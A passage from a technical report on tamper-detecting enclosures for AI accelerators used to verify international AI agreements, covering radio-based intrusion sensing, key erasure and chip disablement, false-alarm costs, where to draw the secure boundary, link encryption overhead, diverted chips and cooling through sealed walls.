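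The team then moved to a working Dell server in a standard 19-inch case. Its lid had 636 holes, but the parts inside left room for a needle under only 170 of them. The radio covered some of these holes poorly because metal parts blocked the signal, so the team limited further tests to 117 holes in the area that the antennas covered well. The published detection rates therefore leave out almost a third of the holes that a needle could enter, though more antennas might cover them.

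For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres while the server ran. The processors switched between idle and full load about every three hours, which changed their temperature by more than 20 degrees. Before the test, the team had taken 300 measurements under varying loads and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. This preparation needs no trial attacks, so a manufacturer could do it for every server.

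The radio detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, depending on the time. A cheaper version built from commercial radio chips, which cost less than $5 each, detected it at 90 to 108. For both results, the team set the alarm threshold just high enough that no measurement of the intact server in the same test exceeded it. This guaranteed zero false alarms in that test, so the experiment did not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm on new data.

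A real attack could be easier or harder to detect than the test. The robot used existing holes, whereas an attacker would have to drill one, and the drill might disturb the radio signal more than a needle does. But the attacker could use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would affect the signal less, or approach the motherboard from below, where it lies close to the case and the radio may detect little. Staat and colleagues did not test these attacks, and they recommend that an independent team try to defeat a finished system.

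Speed is another limit. Ten measurements take about 2.5 seconds, which may be long enough for an attacker to push in a probe and start reading a signal. The team did not try to make the system fast and expects further engineering to shorten the delay.

### Fans and reconfigurable surfaces

Fans disturb the radio signal because their metal parts move. In the 2021 tests, the signal changed sharply when the power supply's fans started and again when the main cooling fans came on. The server's signal stayed fairly stable once the fans were running, and dropping the worst frequencies removed much of the remaining disturbance. Dropping frequencies relied on a choice of 7 gigahertz of spectrum, much of which belongs to other users.

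Four years later, some of the same researchers tried to use much less equipment. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, put a circuit board with 64 small radio reflectors inside a desktop computer. Each reflector has two settings, so the board can send radio waves around the case in a vast number of patterns.

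They tested a 0.3-millimetre needle at 250 positions and a depth of 20 millimetres. With the full 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, the radio detected every insertion. With only 20 megahertz, at one frequency and with the reflectors in a fixed position, it missed 77 percent. At the same frequency, the share of missed needles ranged from 36 to 70 percent across 50 random reflector patterns. The team found that it could choose a good pattern without testing any needles by looking for one in which the waves nearly cancelled each other at the receiving antenna, because a small disturbance then stands out more.

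A fan caused much more trouble in this narrow band. The team first set the threshold with the fan off, using random reflector patterns. With the fan on, an average of 83 percent of measurements of the intact computer triggered false alarms. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 percent of the needles.

The team then searched for a reflector pattern that kept the signal steady while the fan was running. With the original threshold, this pattern cut false alarms to 2.4 percent of measurements and missed 20 percent of the needles. Resetting the threshold for the running fan eliminated false alarms and missed 23 percent of the needles, but the new threshold was again tested on the same measurements used to set it. This is a large improvement, but the system is still far from reliable. At one measurement a minute, a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent would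 produce about 35 false alarms a day.

The reflectors also help against a more capable attacker, such as a state that owns thousands of identical servers. It could practise on one, learn how a needle changes the radio signal, and transmit a second signal that cancels the change. If each enclosure uses a secret reflector pattern, the attacker does not know what to cancel. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the average effect across many patterns but not the current one. At the best frequencies, fewer than 10 percent of needles escaped detection. Both sides of an agreement could inspect this design freely, because only the pattern has to stay secret.

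Neither experiment used a liquid-cooled AI server. Radio sensing should work better in trays without fans, such as those of the Vera Rubin NVL72, although moving coolant could also disturb the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also left long-term stability to later work. As components age, the reference measurement becomes outdated. The system could update it from time to time, but it might then gradually accept an attacker's small changes as normal.

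### Erasing keys and disabling accelerators

The simplest response to an alarm is to erase the keys. Engineers usually keep them in memory that needs constant power, so cutting the power also destroys them. To protect a model's weights, the enclosure should erase those as well, or keep them encrypted so that erasing the key makes them useless.

An attacker might disable the alarm before it sounds. To guard against this, Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal. If one doesn't arrive on time, the Verifier investigates. The machine would have to sign each signal along with a fresh number or the current time, so that the Prover couldn't record a signal and replay it later. A network failure would also stop the signals, but this would only lead to an unnecessary inspection.

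Erased keys and missed signals do not stop a state that breaks an agreement openly, so Petrie and Aarne also describe several ways to disable accelerators permanently.

One method uses capacitors, which store electrical charge while the machine is running. When the enclosure detects tampering, they discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage high enough to destroy it. This requires fairly simple additional circuits and no change to the main die, so Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for existing accelerators.

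An antifuse starts as a break in a circuit and becomes a permanent connection when it receives a high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them across the die and make the chip work only while they remained in the right state. An alarm would change so many that nobody could realistically repair the chip. Antifuses have to be built into the chip from the beginning, so they cannot be added to accelerators already in data centres.

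The most experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface that produces intense heat when the enclosure detects tampering. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 presentation at BSides Las Vegas, reported tests of another way to physically destroy an accelerator, in which several arrangements failed. Anyone installing such a system would also need to protect data-centre staff and meet transport and storage rules.

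All these responses need power at the moment of the attack. If the enclosure had no battery, an attacker could unplug the machine, wait until the sensors stopped working, and open the enclosure. Staat and colleagues therefore treat even a temporary loss of power to the monitoring system as a breach, because nobody can know what happened while the power was off.

The battery can sometimes be outside the enclosure. The ENFORCER uses an external battery, and a warning light comes on when its voltage drops below 3 volts. External power is enough for erasing keys, since disconnecting the battery destroys them. Destroying an accelerator takes energy, so the enclosure has to store enough inside to act after someone cuts the external supply. It also has to act before that energy drains away, or a patient attacker could end up with working accelerators.

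### False alarms and their yearly cost

The false-alarm rate is very important when the response is permanent, and ten days of testing gives only a loose upper limit on it. If an enclosure with a threshold fixed in advance runs for ten days without a false alarm, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below about three per ten days with 95 percent confidence, which still allows almost 110 false alarms a year.

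To show with the same confidence that an enclosure has less than one false alarm in a hundred years, its maker would need about 300 enclosure-years without a false alarm, for example 300 enclosures running for a year. The test would also have to include ageing parts, hot summers, power cuts and rough transport. The anti-tamper radio makes a decision about every 2.5 seconds when it averages ten measurements, or about 12.6 million decisions a year. One false alarm in a hundred years would therefore mean one in about 1.3 billion decisions.

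The cost of a false alarm depends on what the alarm destroys. Suppose a rack holds 72 accelerators that cost $30,000 each, or $2.16 million in total, ignoring the rest of the rack. If a false alarm permanently disables all of them, the loss is $2.16 million. If it only erases the keys, the rack might be out of service for three days while inspectors examine it and install new ones. Over a working life of four years, three days of use are worth about $4,400 of the purchase price.

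| False alarms per rack | Expected yearly loss if the accelerators are destroyed | Expected yearly loss if only the keys are erased |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | $2,160,000 | $4,400 |
| One in 10 years | $216,000 | $440 |
| One in 100 years | $21,600 | $44 |
| One in 1,000 years | $2,160 | $4 |

If an enclosure raised a false alarm once in a hundred years on average and permanently destroyed its accelerators each time, the expected loss over four years would be about 4 percent of their price. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an added cost of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances and 5 percent to satisfy a regulation. The expected loss would take up most of that 5 percent, even before the cost of the enclosure itself. Erasing keys instead would be cheap even with a false alarm every year, as long as someone could restore the machine afterwards. Private Machines, however,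 will not reinitialise an ENFORCER unit after an alarm.

Dividing the rack into smaller enclosures would not necessarily reduce the expected loss. If each of the 18 compute trays had its own enclosure with the same false-alarm rate as one large enclosure, there would be 18 times as many false alarms, each destroying one eighteenth of the accelerators. The owner would lose the same amount on average, but each loss would be smaller and the total would be more predictable.

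False alarms also give a violator some cover. A state with 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would have about 1,400 racks. If each rack had one false alarm in a hundred years on average, the state should expect about 14 a year and could plausibly see anywhere from 7 to 21. Inspectors could easily mistake a few failed attempts to open an enclosure for false alarms unless they examined each rack for signs of drilling. The yearly total is more useful for detecting a large campaign, since hundreds of alarms in one year would be very hard to explain as faults.

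Someone may also trigger the alarm on purpose. Staat and colleagues note that jamming the anti-tamper radio would set off the tamper response. If that response destroyed the Prover's accelerators, a rival state could use jamming to sabotage its AI programme. The paper argues that an attacker would gain nothing from jamming, but that assumes the attacker wants the keys. The metal case blocks much outside interference, but a Prover would want convincing tests before accepting a permanent response.

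### Enclosures for AI hardware

At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a LessWrong recruitment post, jonathan h writes that its product prevents alterations as small as a nanometre to AI chips, which stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling controls on the chip. The company was then hiring engineers to design and build prototypes. No independent test of the company's claim appears to be public.

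The IBM coprocessors and the ENFORCER R1 have the strongest independent evidence, because outside laboratories tested them for certification. Those tests covered the protection of keys in an expansion card or a box whose computer was switched off. The anti-tamper radio has protected a full-sized server while it was running, but its designers attacked it themselves, with the measuring equipment outside the case and no response connected to the alarm. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues mention a later evaluation by Awal and colleagues, who also fitted antennas inside a computer case to detect tampering. This gives the general method some support from another team, but not the system that ran for ten days.

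## Where to draw the secure boundary: board, server, rack or container

Engineers have so far built secure enclosures around expansion cards and small computers. For AI hardware, the enclosure could surround anything from a single accelerator to an entire data centre. A larger enclosure puts more connections out of the Prover's reach, so fewer of them need encryption or monitoring. But the accelerators then spend longer unprotected before someone seals them in, and a single break-in exposes more accelerators.

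### From one accelerator to a pod

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early outline of flexHEG, is vague about the size of the secure enclosure. It describes a checking processor in a "securely assembled chassis", with sensors that detect intrusion and a mechanism that permanently disables the hardware. Its standard is that nobody should be able to bypass the checks, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without destroying the device. It does not cover how to secure the supply chain up to assembly.

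In the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposed a roughly board-sized enclosure around each accelerator, its memory and a separate checking processor. The paper argued that equipping every accelerator was the simplest way to make sure each one followed the rules, and that outsiders could audit a separate chip more easily than circuits built into a manufacturer's secret design. It listed a server-sized enclosure only as an alternative, in which the checks would run on network switches or on the general-purpose processors that control a group of accelerators.

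As of June 2025, Petrie and Aarne had not settled on an enclosure size. They expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around one accelerator. Designers could also use standard dimensions, such as those of the MGX rack that houses the NVL72.

A month later, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues made the case for secure boundaries larger than a single chip but smaller than a data centre. They are most interested in the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together on one task. An NVL72 rack, for example, is a pod of 72 accelerators. Training even a medium-sized model, or running it quickly, takes more than one accelerator, so each handles only a fragment of the work. Petrie and Aarne note that a single accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The data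 going in and out of a whole pod reveals much more about what the Prover is doing with a model.

### What would be inside each wall

The table uses the NVL72 as its example for the tray and the rack.

| Boundary | Inside the wall | Links that cross the wall | Where the checking processor could sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | One accelerator and its memory | NVLink to other accelerators; links to the general-purpose processor and the network | On the accelerator's die, on a small die beside it, or in the memory |
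| Board | In flexHEG's 2024 design, one accelerator with its memory | The same links | On a separate chip next to the accelerator |
| Tray | Four accelerators, network cards and storage drives | NVLink to the switch trays; network, storage and management cables | In a network card or the management controller |
| Rack or pod | 72 accelerators, the switch trays and the backplane | Network, storage and management cables | In the network cards, or in a gateway that all traffic passes through |
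| Shipping container | One or more pods | A connection to an outside network | In a gateway at the container wall, with others at each pod |
| Data centre | Up to many thousands of accelerators, and the staff | Outside data lines, deliveries and people | In gateways at the edge of the building, with others at each pod |

A boundary around the chip package can be in place early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam to alter the circuits inside. A server tray is already a closed metal case, but sealing each tray in an NVL72 would save very little encryption compared with sealing each accelerator. The accelerators exchange data through switches in other trays, so their NVLink traffic would still cross the boundary. A larger saving requires a boundary that also surrounds the switches and the backplane, which in practice means the whole rack.

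Even then, many cables leave the rack. Each compute tray has seven components that could carry data out, including the network cards and the management controller. That makes 126 across the rack, not counting the switch trays. Designers would have to put a check on each route or combine the routes inside the enclosure and send them through one gateway.

Petrie and Aarne favour putting the checking processor on the network card because all data for other racks passes through it. Amazon already fits its own network cards in its NVL72 systems, so a large operator can replace the standard card. The management controller is easier to replace but is not on the main data route, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A network card can also read an accelerator's memory directly, which would help it check what the accelerator is computing. In April 2025, though, NVIDIA's confidential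 computing blocked other companies' devices from reading that memory directly.

A processor at the rack wall cannot monitor traffic between the accelerators inside. If each of the rack's 72 accelerators performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the rack can reach the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's strict threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 161 days without sending anything out. The processor could still calculate an upper bound on the operations performed by counting every accelerator as running at full speed since the last restart. This would protect the Verifier against undercounting, but an honest Prover's rack would use up its allowance even while idle.

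The wall also has to stop the Prover from disguising one forbidden training run as several permitted ones. If a rule caps each run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Prover could stop at the cap, export the partly trained model, and bring it back as if it were ordinary data for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor confirm where incoming data came from. Otherwise, the checking processor could refuse any data whose digital fingerprint an auditor had not recorded at least three months earlier. Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations in ten such runs would then require waiting more than two years.

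### The cost of encrypting the fastest links

If the wall surrounds only one accelerator, its NVLink traffic travels through cables that the Prover can tap or alter. The hardware inside therefore has to encrypt this traffic and attach a code that reveals any change. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work involved for AES-GCM, a common method that does both. They allow about 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for the code. As a share of an H100's computing capacity, the cost is

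share = *B* × 75 / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

where *B* is the number of bytes crossing the link each second, and 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> is the number of simple 8-bit operations an H100 can perform each second.

| Link | Data per second | Share of computing capacity | Equivalent in a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11.4% | 11,400 accelerators |
| NVLink | 900 gigabytes | 3.4% | 3,400 accelerators |
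| PCIe | 128 gigabytes | 0.48% | 480 accelerators |

PCIe is the standard connection between an accelerator and the rest of its server, including the network card. Petrie and Aarne's report states a PCIe result of about 0.5 percent, which is correct for the PCIe speed they give elsewhere, 128 gigabytes a second. However, the printed calculation mistakenly uses the memory speed of 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11 percent.

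Memory traffic needs encryption only if the secure boundary is around the die alone, because the memory is inside the chip package. The choice between a single accelerator and a whole rack is therefore between added costs of about 3.4 percent and 0.5 percent. Encrypting NVLink would account for about two thirds of the 5 percent added cost that Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept under a regulation.

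These are rough estimates of the arithmetic required and are not based on measurements. The 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues also estimated that encrypting NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of the accelerator's computing capacity, but it assumed 60 operations per byte and left out the message authentication code, which reveals changes to the data. Dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently than the accelerator. Network cards with such circuits already handle up to 100 gigabytes a second, but an H100's NVLink is nine times as fast. A board-sized enclosure would need new encryption hardware for each accelerator, while a rack-sized one could use a type of encryption hardware that data centres already buy.

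Designers could reduce the cost for small enclosures by protecting only a random sample of the data. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the sending enclosure attaches a genuine code to some blocks and a meaningless one to the rest, and only the two enclosures can distinguish them. If the receiver checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters a single block will probably succeed, while one who alters 300 has about a 95 percent chance of being caught. The data travels unencrypted, so this would not keep a model secret.

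Encryption also interferes with switches that speed up training by adding up results from many accelerators as the data passes through. These switches cannot add up encrypted data, so each would need keys and its own enclosure. If one enclosure surrounds the whole rack, the switches inside it can work on the data as they do now.

Newer accelerators can do more of the encryption themselves. The H100 can encrypt its PCIe traffic, though this adds some delay. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA had suggested Blackwell might also encrypt NVLink, but they found no public details. Harack and colleagues report that by July NVIDIA was advertising confidential computing across large groups of Blackwell accelerators at nearly the speed of unencrypted work.

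Encryption built into the accelerator would remove much of the cost of a small enclosure, but the Verifier would have to trust the accelerator to encrypt the traffic and keep its keys secret from a state that can attack the chip in a laboratory. The Verifier also cannot easily confirm that the chip has no hidden way to leak keys or skip encryption. A rack-sized enclosure keeps the NVLink cables out of the Prover's reach, so neither side has to rely on the accelerator to protect the traffic they carry.

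The drawback is that data moves unencrypted through the whole rack, so one altered component inside could read everything that passes through it. Harack and colleagues point out that inspecting a random sample of chips does not help much here, because a single bad part is enough. Encrypting data between accelerators would limit the damage, so a designer might still use the chips' built-in encryption inside the enclosure as an extra layer.

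### Older and opaque chips

Checking an advanced chip after it has been made is extremely difficult. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. No one can prove that two chips are identical either, so taking apart a few dozen gives little certainty about the rest. States could use simpler chips that both sides can inspect, but these would be slower. They could also jointly supervise the production of advanced chips, but companies such as NVIDIA and its manufacturer TSMC would have to expose valuable trade secrets.

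An enclosure avoids much of this problem because the opaque chip sits inside it, while the checks run on simpler hardware that handles everything going in and out. It also works for chips that have no useful security features, which could include accelerators already installed and those of countries that cannot buy NVIDIA's latest models. Petrie and Aarne treat the accelerator as a black box in this design, which would also make the design quicker to adapt to a new type of accelerator.

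Harack and colleagues suggest a gateway for each pod that produces cryptographic commitments, which are short fingerprints of the data entering or leaving the pod. The Verifier receives only the fingerprints, so it does not learn the Prover's secrets. Later, the Prover loads the original data into a jointly checked computer in a neutral place. That computer confirms that the data matches the fingerprints, tests whether the work followed the rules, and reports only the result. The Prover cannot substitute a harmless-looking record because that record's fingerprints would not match.

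The gateway has to be fast, yet simple enough for rivals to trust, and nobody has shown that one device can be both. At H100 speeds, 72 accelerators can move about 65 terabytes a second over NVLink and about 9 terabytes a second over PCIe. A gateway at the rack wall therefore has at most about a seventh as much to record as one that records the NVLink traffic. If the two sides cannot agree on a device, Harack and colleagues propose installing two or three, one each from the Prover, the Verifier and perhaps a third party, and requiring them to produce the same fingerprints.

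Monitoring a boundary can miss leaks, because an accelerator with a backdoor could hide secrets in the last digits of ordinary numbers, where they look like rounding errors. Harack and colleagues therefore treat a monitored boundary as one check among several. In a data centre, they would monitor one boundary around the building and another around each pod, so that anyone smuggling data out over the network would have to defeat at least two gateways. They add that an attacker with physical access would drastically weaken this protection, so the gateways need tamper protection as much as the accelerators do.

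### Shipping containers and whole data centres

A military organisation may refuse any check that reveals where its computers are, because an enemy could then attack them. For this case, Harack and colleagues describe a data centre in a standard shipping container. Both sides examine the hardware at a facility they control jointly, then seal the container and start its monitoring systems. The Prover then takes the container to a location of its choice.

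The Verifier stays in contact with the container by sending frequent challenges, which the container signs with its secret keys. The accelerators, switches and tamper sensors can each have their own key, so an attacker would have to steal several without triggering an alarm. The signed answers travel through the Prover's network, which disguises where they come from. If the answers stop for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the Prover has to bring the container back for inspection.

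The monitoring could still reveal the container's location. The Verifier might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earth tremor and note exactly when the container's sensors register it. A few such events from different places would pinpoint the container. The time each signed answer takes could also help reveal the location, as in the location checks for exported chips, so the Prover would have to add delays. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, but less precise sensors are worse at detecting tampering.

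A missed signal is also less useful to the Verifier than it would be from a rack in a known building. Inspectors cannot visit a container if they don't know where it is, so they depend on the Prover to bring it in. By then, a state that has decided to leave the agreement could have opened the container and started using the accelerators. Harack and colleagues call the proposal highly speculative. They suggest that states might use containers only for running finished models and keep training in large data centres at known locations. A state that left the agreement would then risk attacks on its training centres but keep its mobile computers, so its rivals would have less reason to strike first.

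A secure boundary around an entire data centre doesn't require redesigning the racks. Inspectors can compare the equipment with a declared plan, then watch the doors, cables and deliveries, much as they have under nuclear arms agreements. But people and spare parts cross this boundary every day, and the Verifier has to be sure that nobody brings in a hidden transmitter. Smaller electronics make this harder, and Harack and colleagues mention small drones as one way to get a device inside. The Prover's own staff also work within arm's reach of the accelerators, so securing the building gives weak protection against the state that owns it unless the racks inside have their own secure enclosures.

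### Accelerators diverted before sealing

An enclosure controls only the accelerators inside it. Racks are assembled long after their chips are made, and in the meantime the Prover could run some of those chips in an ordinary server. The 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues has the same weakness, which they call a major potential downside of putting the checking processor on a separate chip. If the processor were part of the accelerator's die, every chip would leave the factory with it, but this would bring back the problems of trusting an opaque chip and waiting years for a new design.

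One remedy is to keep an inventory. The factory records the identity of each accelerator, and inspectors later check the list against the accelerators in sealed racks. Counting is easier because there are few manufacturers, and built-in keys can identify accelerators such as the H100. The flexHEG memo aimed to avoid central chip registries, location tracking and inspections. That might be possible if every accelerator had its own protection, but a rack-sized enclosure makes a registry necessary again.

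Small errors in an inventory can matter. If a state owns a million accelerators and inspectors fail to account for 1 percent, the missing 10,000 are almost five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The Prover might have reported them as broken or lost, so inspectors would need to see the remains. A few million leading accelerators existed by mid-2025, and many have changed hands, some through smugglers who left no reliable records. A state with its own chip factories could also understate their output or build a secret factory. Harack and colleagues suggest tracking the specialised machines that chip factories need, which would help inspectors find a hidden factory but would not show exactly how many chips it had made.

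Another remedy is to make each accelerator depend on a paired checking processor. The manufacturer could ship accelerators locked. At startup, each accelerator would send its checking processor a random number and begin work only if the processor returned the number signed with the right key. A stolen accelerator would then be useless until someone defeated the lock, so small gaps in the inventory would be less serious.

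Pairing works only if the manufacturer builds it in before giving up control of the accelerator. Chips already in use would need new firmware, and an owner who planned to divert them would not install it. The lock also depends on the accelerator's own security, so a voltage fault or a shared firmware flaw could defeat it. The Verifier has to trust the manufacturer, since a state that controls the manufacturer could secretly order unlocked chips. Rack-sized enclosures are appealing largely because they can hold older and opaque chips, which are the hardest to pair.

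### Accelerators taken out of an enclosure

A state could also open a sealed rack, remove the accelerators and use them to train models somewhere else, even if the enclosure has erased its keys. This may be acceptable if the agreement only requires that violations be detected. The rack stops sending signed signals, the inventory shows which accelerators it held, and inspectors can ask to see them. A state that wants to hide its violation gains little from accelerators it must account for within days, though a state that breaks the agreement openly can ignore the inspectors' request.

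Pairing helps here too, because an accelerator does not start without its paired processor. When the enclosure detects an intruder, it can destroy the processor's key and leave the accelerator intact. After a false alarm, inspectors could pair the accelerator with a new processor. This makes pairing much cheaper than destroying the accelerators, as long as the pairing can't be bypassed. However, once a state has removed the accelerators, it can spend as long as it likes looking for a way to bypass the pairing, and it can practise on hundreds of identical chips.

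Permanent disablement leaves the attacker only broken hardware to study. Harack and colleagues compare such mechanisms to the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. In a rack, however, the alarm has to reach all 72 accelerators. If the mechanism fails in a quarter of them, the attacker gets 18 working accelerators. The mechanism also has to detect the break-in, and it does not protect accelerators that the Prover diverted before sealing or spares in a storeroom.

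A state that leaves an agreement can seize whatever is on its territory, so the parties could keep some sealed racks in a neutral country. The Prover would then find it much harder to remove them, but it would have to trust the host country not to seize them or cut off its access. Few states are likely to accept this for the accelerators that their military or largest companies depend on.

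## Cooling, power and cables through a sealed wall

A secure enclosure would ideally have no openings, but nearly all the electricity that enters an AI rack turns into heat, which has to leave as fast as the power comes in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and fast links between chips as unsolved problems for tamper-proof enclosures, because both have to pass through the wall.

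### Heat loads and the openings they need

A cryptographic coprocessor is small enough to avoid this problem. A card powered by a short expansion slot can draw about 25 watts, and its heat escapes through its case into the air moving through the server. One 1,200-watt accelerator gives off as much heat as 48 such cards. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that each accelerator in NVIDIA's latest rack can draw up to 2,300 watts, or 1,800 in a more efficient setting that operators select in software.

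A sealed rack cannot lose enough heat through bare metal walls. In still air, a metal cabinet loses roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the room. A rack has about 8 square metres of surface, so at 20 degrees above room temperature it would lose only 1.6 of the 86 kilowatts that its 72 accelerators give off.

Air or liquid therefore has to carry the heat out. The flow needed is

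flow = *P* / (*ρ* × *c* × Δ*T*)

where *P* is the heat in watts, *ρ* is the density of the air or liquid, *c* is the energy that warms one kilogram of it by one degree, and Δ*T* is how much it warms on the way through. If air warms by 15 degrees, 86 kilowatts requires about 4.8 cubic metres a second. At 5 metres a second, that takes an opening of almost one square metre, plus another of the same size for the air to leave. The whole front of a rack measures only about 1.3 square metres.

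A litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature. A flow of 2 litres a second that warms by 10 degrees Celsius removes about 80 kilowatts of heat. At 2 metres a second, this flow needs a pipe less than 4 centimetres across, plus a second pipe for the return.

| Heat source | Heat | Air flow | Each air opening | Water flow | Each water pipe |
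|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator at 1,200 watts | 1.2 kW | 0.07 m³/s | 0.013 m² | 0.03 litres/s | 0.4 cm |
| 72 accelerators at 1,200 watts | 86 kW | 4.8 m³/s | 0.96 m² | 2.1 litres/s | 3.6 cm |
| Full Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 227 kW | 12.5 m³/s | 2.5 m² | 5.4 litres/s | 5.9 cm |
| 144 accelerators at 3,600 watts | 518 kW | 28.7 m³/s | 5.7 m² | 12.4 litres/s | 8.9 cm |

The full-rack figure is the cooling capacity per rack in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The last row uses the 3,600 watts that Tom's Hardware expects for NVIDIA's next accelerator, Rubin Ultra. A current rack would need air openings larger than its front, while even the future rack needs pipes less than 9 centimetres across.

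Liquid cooling helps much less if it removes only part of the heat. According to Chu and colleagues, liquid removed 85 percent of the heat in the previous generation of trays, and air removed the other 15 percent. If the same split applied to a whole 120-kilowatt rack, air would have to remove 18 kilowatts, which would take two openings of about 0.2 square metres each.

Vera Rubin trays need no such openings. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes trays with closed front panels, each with one coolant inlet and one outlet. The coolant enters at up to 45 degrees Celsius and leaves at about 55, the same 10-degree rise as in the water example. The coolant is a quarter propylene glycol, so it has to flow a few percent faster than pure water.

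### Letting the heat out

Petrie and Aarne outline four ways to cool a sealed machine. All four are proposals without published temperatures or sizes, so the estimates below are rough and based on typical material properties.

The wall could pass between each chip and its cold plate, which would keep the coolant entirely outside. This part of the wall would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across it is

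Δ*T* = *P* × *t* / (*k* × *A*)

where *t* is its thickness, *A* its area and *k* its thermal conductivity. Suppose 1,200 watts pass through 16 square centimetres, roughly the area of the two dies in one of these accelerators. A plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick, similar to those that carry tamper meshes, would need a difference of about 375 degrees, which would destroy the chip. Half a millimetre of aluminium nitride, a ceramic that conducts heat well, would need only about 2 degrees, plus a few more where it touches the surfaces on either side.

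NVIDIA already puts liquid metal between the lid of its Rubin chip and the cold plate, which suggests that the chip has little room to run hotter. One cold plate covers a whole Vera Rubin board, including memory and voltage regulators, so the ceramic would have to fit parts of different heights. This design needs no opening in the enclosure for cooling, but anyone who lifted off the cold plate would be within a few millimetres of the die. The ceramic would therefore need sensors that work at the chip's temperature.

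For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with metallised foam. Air can pass through the foam, but a tool would have no straight path, and a radio sensor could check the foam's shape. The pores should be small enough to keep the radio signal from escaping. Staat and colleagues drilled 2.5-millimetre holes in their test cases and found a negligible effect on shielding, because the radio waves were 3 to 14 centimetres long.

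The sensor may have more trouble checking the foam itself. According to Staat and colleagues, the radio's weak zone near a metal wall extends about a quarter of a wavelength, or 0.8 to 3.5 centimetres here. Thin foam would lie entirely within this zone, so an attacker might push a fine wire through much of it unnoticed. Foam also resists airflow. Halving the air speed would reduce this resistance but double the area needed, to about 2 square metres on each side for 86 kilowatts. Air cooling takes up space inside as well. NVIDIA says full liquid cooling shrinks a system from six rack units of height to two.

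Another way to let air through is to keep the tamper mesh moving. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) describes a working proof of concept in which the mesh spins around stationary electronics. An accelerometer on the mesh detects any attempt to slow it down. The mesh can be coarse because an attacker would have to work on it while it moves fast. If it has four upright strips and makes 1,000 turns a minute, a strip passes each point every 15 milliseconds. Air can flow through the gaps, but a strip would hit any probe left in one.

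HIIG, the research institute where they worked, claims that this design allows about 100 times the cooling capacity of ordinary hardware security modules, which would be enough for a server. Enclosing a whole rack would be much harder, because the cylinder around it would be about 1.2 metres across, and at 1,000 turns a minute its rim would have to withstand almost 700 times the force of gravity. The mesh also moves slowly near its axis, so that area needs separate protection.

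Running coolant pipes through the wall barely raises chip temperatures, because the liquid still flows straight to the cold plates. A current rack would need two openings about 6 centimetres across. If each tray had its own enclosure, its two pipes could each be just over a centimetre across, but the rack would need 36 pipes for its compute trays alone.

An attacker could push a tool along a 6-centimetre pipe until it is inside the enclosure, then drill out through the side of the pipe. Petrie and Aarne suggest a protective layer that lets liquid through, as the foam does for air. Designers could also divide the flow among about 100 tubes, each 6 millimetres across. The narrow tubes would keep out larger tools but resist the flow more, so the pumps would have to work harder.

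This design is the closest to equipment already on sale. Iceotope makes a sealed chassis for AI servers that holds a non-conductive cooling liquid, with coolant and network connections on the outside. The chassis is designed for cooling. It monitors the pumps, temperature and liquid level, but its listed monitoring functions do not include tamper detection.

The most tightly sealed of the liquid-cooled designs keeps the inner coolant in a closed loop. At the wall, a heat exchanger passes the heat through thin metal plates to a separate liquid outside. No liquid crosses the wall, but the coolant inside has to be warmer than the coolant outside. The plate area needed is

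*A* = *P* / (*U* × Δ*T*)

where *U* measures how easily heat passes between the liquids. With a typical value of 5,000 watts per square metre per degree and a 5-degree difference, a 227-kilowatt rack needs about 9 square metres of plates. Folded into a compact stack, they would take up about as much space as a small suitcase.

If the outside coolant arrived at 45 degrees, the inner coolant would reach the chips at about 50. To bring it back to 45, the data centre would have to supply coolant at 40. NVIDIA cites industry estimates that, at sites that use chillers, each degree of increase in coolant temperature saves about 4 percent of cooling energy. Supplying coolant 5 degrees colder could therefore use roughly 20 percent more cooling energy at such a site.

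Designers might avoid this drawback by moving an existing heat exchanger inside the wall. Liquid-cooled data centres commonly use one to separate the building's water from the cleaner coolant in the racks. The pump for the inner loop would then also have to be inside the enclosure, where technicians could not easily replace it.

Closed loops can also overheat in warm rooms. *HeatCache* (2026), a paper on running language models in small server rooms, reports that sealed loops inside a server settle at a higher temperature under sustained work in a warm room. The accelerators may then slow down to protect themselves. These servers use accelerators of 300 to 700 watts, so a rack of 2,300-watt accelerators would have less margin before overheating.

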